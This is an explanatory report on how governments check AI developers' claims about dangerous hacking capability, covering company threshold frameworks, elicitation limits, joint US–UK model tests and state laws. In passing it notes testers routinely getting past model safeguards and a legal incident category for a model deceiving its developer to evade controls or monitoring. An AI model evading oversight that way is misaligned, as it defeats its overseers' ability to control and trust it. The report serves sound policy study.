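# Government checks on AI developers' claims of dangerous cyber capability

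## What a threshold claim says and what it would mean to check it

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities such as hacking and publish some account of the results. Most large developers also publish a safety framework, which defines capability thresholds and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches one. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company says a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold claim is the developer's statement that a model has reached, has not reached, or may have reached a threshold. Since 2023, governments have tried to learn of these claims early and sometimes to test them.

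OpenAI made one such claim in *Path to Astra* (2026), a 1 September post announcing that its newest model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the tests and judged the results. Its rules commit it to outside testing only if it thinks a release warrants it, and then "when available and feasible". The rules don't require anyone outside the company to check the claim.

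*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, reports that every member firm names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that setting and evaluating thresholds for them "can be challenging".

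### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. A model meets Critical if, with no human involved, it can find zero-days of "all severity levels" and build working exploits for them across "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and for which no patch exists, and an exploit is code that uses a flaw to carry out an attack. A model also meets Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when the user supplies only a goal. A hardened target is a system with up-to-date defences built to resist attack.

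Developing exploits and carrying out a full attack are different skills. A model might produce exploits for browsers and operating systems but be unable to plan an intrusion into a company, from first foothold to stolen data. Another might run an original attack on a defended network using stolen passwords and no zero-day exploits. The label "Critical" doesn't specify which of these a model did, so a checker first has to know which condition the developer thinks the model met.

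A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to existing kinds of attack, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". In general, OpenAI uses High to mean a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm, and Critical to mean a new route without ready precedent. Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, while a model at Critical needs them during development. OpenAI committed in 2025 to halt further development at Critical until it had specified those safeguards.

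The line between High and Critical is not sharp. In December 2025 OpenAI explained High more plainly as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. Zero-days against defended systems therefore appear at both levels, and Critical differs only in breadth (all severities, many critical systems) and the absence of a human. Because the definition doesn't specify a number for "many", two competent testers could look at the same exploits and disagree about the level, and further testing would not settle the disagreement.

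OpenAI's procedure allows for that kind of judgment. Every covered model goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores set beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with any other evidence it has. It can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a study by an outside evaluator. It then sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject them.

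### Why claims from different developers do not compare

Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold is of a different type, defined by consequences. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Applying this threshold requires estimating how many attackers would use the model, how much better they would do with it and how much damage would follow. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses one, the company analyses it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan may include moving the alert threshold if the company judges that the model is still far from the uplift level and the risk is acceptable. A commentary on the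 April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several changes but found that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has no cyber row in its main table of thresholds. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lists four thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems placed where they could commit serious sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence, with tiers of capability, in a separate compliance framework written for a Californian transparency law. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026), which is the report published with the model on its test results and safeguards, also presents cyber tests separately from the evaluations under the scaling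 policy. Anthropic can therefore publish striking hacking results without making any threshold claim under that policy.

Shared labels can mislead because the same word has different consequences in different frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of developers by an advocacy group, describes one framework with the levels moderate, high and critical, where "high" means that the company does not release the model. OpenAI can sell a High model once its safeguards are good enough. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes cyber risk more broadly and includes lowering the barriers to entry for attackers.

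If OpenAI reported a model at Critical and Google DeepMind reported one at Cyber uplift level 1, nobody could infer from those reports which model is better at hacking. A model that made thousands of mediocre criminals somewhat more effective might meet Google DeepMind's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

A threshold can be easier to check than any of these. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has a cyber tier that a model reaches when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider could rerun that measurement. But solving timed exercises is different from what people fear, such as an attack on a defended hospital network. METR offers the text as an illustration, not as its view of an ideal framework.

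### Three forms of claim and two ways to be wrong

"Reached" is the easiest claim to demonstrate. If a model builds a working attack on a current, fully patched system, an outsider can run the attack and watch it work, though people may still disagree about whether one or five such attacks count as "many".

A claim that a model has not reached a threshold rests on what testers failed to make it do. For example, OpenAI placed its models before Astra at High rather than Critical, and Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research. The weak point in such claims is elicitation, the effort a tester makes, with tools, prompts and computing time, to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. Anthropic (2026) described the same difficulty in February, though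 for AI research rather than hacking. It said that confidently ruling out its threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In October 2024, Anthropic had admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but outside readers had little means of checking this.

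"Cannot rule out" falls between these claims. OpenAI used the phrase about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), about three weeks before the firmer claim. It is useful because it lets a company strengthen its safeguards before the evidence is complete. It is also almost impossible to refute, since it reports the developer's uncertainty. A checker can only try to establish one of the firmer claims in its place.

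A developer that wrongly says its model has not reached a threshold releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Wrongly saying that the threshold has been reached does less obvious harm. The company withholds a useful model or restricts it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Defenders may prepare for attacks the model cannot carry out and neglect the ones that are coming. The claim can also serve as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release freely makes it sound worth paying for.

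Developers tend to give less evidence for "not reached" than for "reached", although "not reached" needs more if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. OpenAI's rules permit this imbalance. When the automated tests stay below their indicative scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude on that basis alone that a model is below High or Critical, and recommend no further action. The reason is practical, since a company that frequently releases models cannot commission months of expert work on each one.

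One developer's wrong claim could also affect another's decisions. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do, reasoning that its own release adds little risk if similar models with few protections are already available. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only after it has rigorously confirmed this and said so publicly.

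### Capability and safeguards

A threshold claim concerns what a model can do. Public safety also depends on safeguards, the measures that stop people from using the capability or the model from using it unprompted. OpenAI covers the two in separate documents. A Capabilities Report contains the test results, and a Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could occur, the measures against each, evidence of how well they work, and the remaining risk.

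Measuring capability and measuring safeguards require opposite test conditions. To measure capability, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since an attacker might find a way past the refusals. To measure safeguards, a tester tries to get around the filters and monitoring running in the product as customers receive it. If someone asks the public version for an exploit and it refuses, they learn something about the safeguards but almost nothing about the capability.

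Anthropic's release of one model in two configurations illustrates the difference between a claim about capability and a claim about safeguards. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. A finding about the underlying model's hacking ability applies to both configurations, while evidence that the safeguards work applies only to Fable 5.

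The two findings also change differently over time. Better tools can draw more ability out of an unchanged model, so a capability result tends to become an underestimate. A safeguard result can stop being true within hours if someone finds a new way past the filters, and become true again when the developer fixes the gap. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may be able to remove the safeguards entirely, as Google DeepMind notes in explaining its security rules. A government that has confirmed a claim of Critical has therefore not confirmed that the model is safe to release. OpenAI made both claims about Astra on the same day.

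### The ladder of checks

Verification means that someone other than the developer checks a threshold claim. Some checks are much more thorough than others, and the word "tested" in an announcement rarely indicates how thorough the check was. The table ranges from notification, which involves no verification, to decision-making power.

| Check | Access it needs | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
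| Notification | The developer's statement | Officials' ignorance of a claim or an incident |
| Reading the developer's evidence | Test reports with few or no redactions | Conclusions that outrun the results, missing tests, weak elicitation |
| Rerunning its tests | The tests, the same model version, the same tools and settings | Mistakes, lucky runs, selective reporting |
| Running new tests | A version with minimal refusals, its written reasoning, computing time, skilled staff | Abilities the developer missed, high scores on problems the model saw in training |
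| Auditing the whole process | Internal records, staff, past decisions | Late or skipped tests, broken commitments, results the company left out |
| Approval before release | The findings of other checks, and legal power to refuse | A release that the evidence does not support |

Notifying a government takes little effort, and its value depends on what triggers it. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. If the company wrongly concluded that a model had not reached that level, it would not trigger the notification.

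Anthropic has set out an unusually detailed procedure for having outsiders review its evidence. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company receive its risk reports with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning, any disagreement with its main claims, and whether the public redactions are justified. It commits to this review only when a report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review. A hacking result alone would not require one. Such reviewers can also assess only what the developer chose to measure and write down.

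Rerunning the developer's tests checks more than reviewing its documents does, but it repeats any flaws in the tests. If the original problems were too easy, or had leaked into the training data, a second team will get the same misleading score. New tests can avoid these flaws, but they require much more access. In METR's example, the developer gives outside evaluators its most capable versions, including ones with minimal safety measures, along with the models' reasoning traces. The evaluators also need somewhere secure to work, because they will be letting a capable model carry out attacks. Even then, a failed attack is ambiguous, because an outside team with two weeks and a modest computing budget may have tried less hard than a hostile state would.

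An audit examines the company's conduct. Anthropic plans to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and says this review will not judge substantive outcomes. The company's own review in 2024 found the kind of problems an auditor might find, namely the gaps in elicitation and one round of evaluations that finished three days late. An audit can catch a company that breaks its rules, but a company that carefully follows poor rules can still pass.

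Approval before release is the only step at which a public body could stop a model. But approval produces no evidence of its own, so an agency that relies on the developer's documents knows no more than any other reader of them. It may also come too late, because the company may have been using the model internally for months before the agency rules on its release. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development because a model could be stolen or take unauthorised actions at that stage.

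## 2023–2024: company thresholds and the first government tests

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed that their own staff and outsiders would red-team their systems, meaning they would attack them or try to make them do harm. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House document that sets out the promises, lists cyber capabilities among the subjects to test, including how a system can help someone find and exploit software flaws. The companies also promised public reports on major new models, covering dangerous capabilities as far as they could responsibly disclose them. *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, a KTVZ news report from the time, said this was the first time the companies had jointly agreed to let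 outside experts test their systems before release.

The promises contained no capability thresholds and named no body to check whether companies kept them. They applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover a new model that only matched OpenAI's GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

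Officials presented the promises as temporary. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, called them "a bridge to where we need to go", and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, said in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises were valuable only as a step towards binding rules.

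### Companies write thresholds and governments found institutes

Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023, which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. OpenAI followed in December with a draft of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in several categories, including cybersecurity. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, with two cyber thresholds. A model reached one if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and the other if it could enable an amateur to carry out a sophisticated and severe attack.

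Governments encouraged this work but did not take it over. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain turned an existing taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model.

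Thresholds became an international expectation at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It would define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies would set these levels themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks, so a company could honour the commitments without any outside checks as long as it disclosed this.

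### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives as one example a model that enables "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards.

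That definition resembles a cyber capability threshold, but officials didn't use it to decide who had to report. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. A company can count operations before training starts, so the rule was easy to apply and gave early warning. However, the count indicates little about hacking ability. In September 2024 the Commerce Department also observed that the 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

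Companies above the limit had to report three main things:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance on how to conduct those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain subjects, including finding software flaws and building exploits. A company that had not run cyber tests had no such results to report, and no company had to state whether its model had reached a threshold in its own framework.

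The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The Act also lets the government demand information, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department used the first of these powers for a mandatory survey of AI developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed regular reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

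Under the proposal, a company would email the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would do the same. The bureau would reply with questions about training, security and red-team results. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete a deficient answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. The bureau would keep the answers confidential. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

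This procedure provided almost no verification. Officials could notice a missing test or a contradiction and ask about it, but the proposal included no procedure for them to run their own tests or inspect a company, even though the Act allowed inspections. It also did not make release depend on reporting, so a company could start selling a model while the bureau was still waiting for its answers. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute recommended two changes that would have helped: fuller reporting, to give a more valid picture of red-team results, and a confidential channel for workers at the companies, which would have given officials a source other than the company's official answer.

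Others thought the order already went too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden was stretching it into a power to regulate AI. The reporting duty was the easiest part to defend, because the Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of the industrial base. The objection would have been stronger if the government had tried to use the Act to block a model's release.

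President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, while the reporting rule was still a proposal, so courts never had to settle the matter. His Executive Order 14409, of 2026, set up a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says this review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

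Governments began testing models by agreement with developers. UK AISI tested the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with US AISI. In August, US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, which came out in December. They gave each developer their findings before the public release.

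NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the length of access only as "a limited period". The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explains the method in much more detail. Each institute ran its own cyber tests using "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Working as an agent, the model proposed a command, the testers' software ran it on an isolated Linux machine, and the model used the result to choose its next step.

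UK AISI used 47 exercises: 15 from a public competition and 32 that experts wrote privately, which made it less likely that the model had seen the answers in training. Its experts rated difficulty on a scale that began with a technically competent person with little knowledge of security, then an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience, and ended with a well-resourced nation state. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 exercises from professional competitions. The table gives the share of exercises that a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

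| Exercises | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, technical non-expert level (29) | 90% | 82% |
| UK AISI, apprentice level (14) | 36% | 29% |
| US AISI, Cybench (40) | 32.5% | 35% |

The second and third rows each reflect a difference of one exercise, so they can't establish which model was the better hacker. The evidence of the upgraded model's limits was clearer. It failed all eight exercises in planning and carrying out attacks that required at least apprentice skills. UK AISI staff also gave the model progressively more help on tasks it had failed. In one, it repeatedly found two of three flaws but could not exploit the third, even with hints. In another, it could not write a working exploit even after testers gave it the correct strategy and part of the code.

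The institutes acknowledged reasons why a real attacker might do better. They had spent far less on computing than a human expert would have cost for the same work, and UK AISI had tried only one agent design. The testers' own software also caused some failures. Scores rose when UK AISI fixed a faulty programming tool and changed how it gave the model the target's address, and it thought further improvements were possible. These elicitation problems affect government testers as much as developers.

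Most of UK AISI's exercises were at the two lowest levels, and none were at nation-state level. They could show that a model was weak but could not have confirmed that one had reached a threshold like OpenAI's Critical, which requires attacks on hardened real-world systems. The institutes compared the model with other models rather than with Anthropic's thresholds, and warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that it was "safe or appropriate for release". US AISI got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods, and UK AISI found that it could do so routinely.

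NIST describes the same arrangement for o1, with limited access before release and tests of biology, cyber and software development, but not of safeguards. The model solved 45% of US AISI's 40 public exercises, against 35% for the best comparison model.

These scores are now out of date. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026, succeeds at them 73% of the time.

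### California's SB 1047

While the two institutes were negotiating access, California's legislature tried to make outside checks compulsory by passing SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. It defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

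The bill would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down completely. Before using the model commercially or releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and to hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked every year whether the developer had complied. The developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report, and the state's attorney general could have asked for the full one. The bill did not require the auditor to test the model, but even a yearly compliance check went further than the proposed federal reporting rule.

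Wiener argued that the bill only asked large companies to do the testing they had already promised. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. After the legislature adopted some of Anthropic's proposed amendments, the company wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that risks with national security implications belonged with the federal government. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would harm academic research and openly released models, because the original developer might be held responsible for what others did with a modified copy. Her objection has some force for cyber risk, because once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't shut down everyone's copies or keep its safeguards in place.

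Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting or made important decisions. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on better evidence.

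The first argument is a fair criticism of any rule that uses computing power to decide whom it covers, including the Biden order. It is a better reason to extend the rules to dangerous small models than to exempt the large ones. The second argument makes sense for AI that approves loans or assists doctors. It is weaker for hacking, because attackers choose where to use a model, and one sold for ordinary programming can be used to attack a hospital. A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which requires disclosure but not an independent audit.

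### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what the voluntary approach achieved. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The 16 include Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

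The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where eleven scored zero and none scored above 66.7%. The average for that category is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section, but the higher figure is inconsistent with the scores reported in the same section.

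Two of the questions are directly relevant to government checks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with a government, both through their agreements with US AISI. They were also the only companies that could show red-teaming for all the risks listed in the commitments, including cyber.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had made public. Apart from the promise to publish reports, the commitments didn't require companies to publish proof, and some may have had good security reasons for saying little about how they guard their model weights. A company also earned the same point for a practice it would have adopted without any promise to the White House, so a high score may not reflect the effect of the commitments. The researchers recommended that future commitments specify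 what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to report on their progress, for instance after six months.

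## 2025–2026: American state laws on disclosure and audit

In 2025, American states began to turn the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, starting with California. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group on the most advanced models. Its June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, which he signed on 29 September. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. New York and Illinois then adopted most of California's wording. According to MultiState's legislative update *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws are nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, except that Illinois also requires a yearly audit.

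### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same number the Biden order used. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a model can pass 10²⁶ after its original training run. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that bear on threshold claims apply only to large developers.

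The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly for cyberattacks. The general test is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help to a human is enough for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but for cyberattacks the model must act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang used a model to shut down a hospital network and directed the attack itself, the attack would fall outside this part of the definition. OpenAI's Critical threshold matches the definition fairly well, but its High threshold matches less well because a model can meet it by helping human attackers.

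Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include setting capability thresholds and assessing models against them, applying safeguards, using third parties to assess risks, protecting model weights, and managing the risks of using its models internally. The act doesn't specify which thresholds to set or which tests to run. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It doesn't need approval for changes, so it can lawfully weaken a threshold if it explains why.

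Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took to meet its framework. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

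Other information goes only to the state. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Officials can receive these summaries months before a release, when the public has no report to read. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

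A frontier developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
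- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The list does not include threshold claims, so SB 53 does not require a developer to notify anyone when it concludes that its model has reached Critical. Officials might learn of it from the next summary on internal use, or only when the public does. A developer also would not usually have to report that its model had broken into a company's computers if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion and the model had not deceived its developer.

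SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks this ban or fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish reports and disclose incidents. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

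No state official is assigned to check whether a developer's risk assessment is correct. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and from January 2027 it will publish an anonymised account of them each year. The act gives it no power to test a model or demand the results behind a summary.

Employees may be a better source of contrary evidence because they may know, for example, that the company skipped a test. A developer may not silence or punish staff responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they have reasonable cause to report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give the person who made one a monthly update.

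### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the original bill required yearly safety reviews and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the amendments reduced the number of companies that count as large developers by replacing a definition based on computing power with one based on revenue.

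The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires a framework, a release report and internal-risk summaries, and it bans false statements, but it also requires developers to describe their approach "in detail". Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

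New York also creates a dedicated regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers will pay its costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. The act requires the statement to give names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but nothing about what a model can do. It also has no procedure for rejecting a statement on safety grounds. The office's power to make rules may matter more, because the office can consider further reporting requirements. It might use that power to ask for prompt notification of threshold claims, which no state law requires.

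### Illinois's SB 315 and the yearly audit

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Skadden. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that some duties, including the audit, begin a year later.

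| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
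| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a large frontier developer in the same way as the other two states' laws. Each such developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the findings. The audit section does not specify an auditing standard written for AI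 models or a public body that approves auditors, so each developer chooses its own auditor from those who meet the general requirements.

The auditor checks compliance with the part of the act on frameworks, and DLA Piper (2026), also a law firm, reads the act the same way. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to test a model, but it entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. That probably covers raw test results, but the act doesn't mention access to the model. If a developer promises eight cyber tests in its framework, the auditor can find out whether it ran all eight and acted on the results, but has no duty to ask whether the tests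 were too easy.

An audit could go further, because the same part of the act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Checking compliance with that ban could mean asking whether a claim such as "not reached" was reasonable given the company's own evidence. The act doesn't settle how far auditors should take this, and a developer choosing its auditor has reason to prefer one that reads the duty narrowly.

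Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General. Redactions still apply if officials ask for access to the report. The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor may therefore know much more about a model than the officials who enforce the law.

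### California's rules for verifiers and auditors

California passed two laws on outside checks in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to undergo one. The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, a process for designating auditors of AI model risks as "independent verification organizations". The agency will consider whether applicants can assess a model's risks, have enough technical staff, and are independent of the companies they assess, as well as how they handle conflicts of interest. It must also set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example when a verifier misrepresents its work or has lapses in its own cybersecurity.

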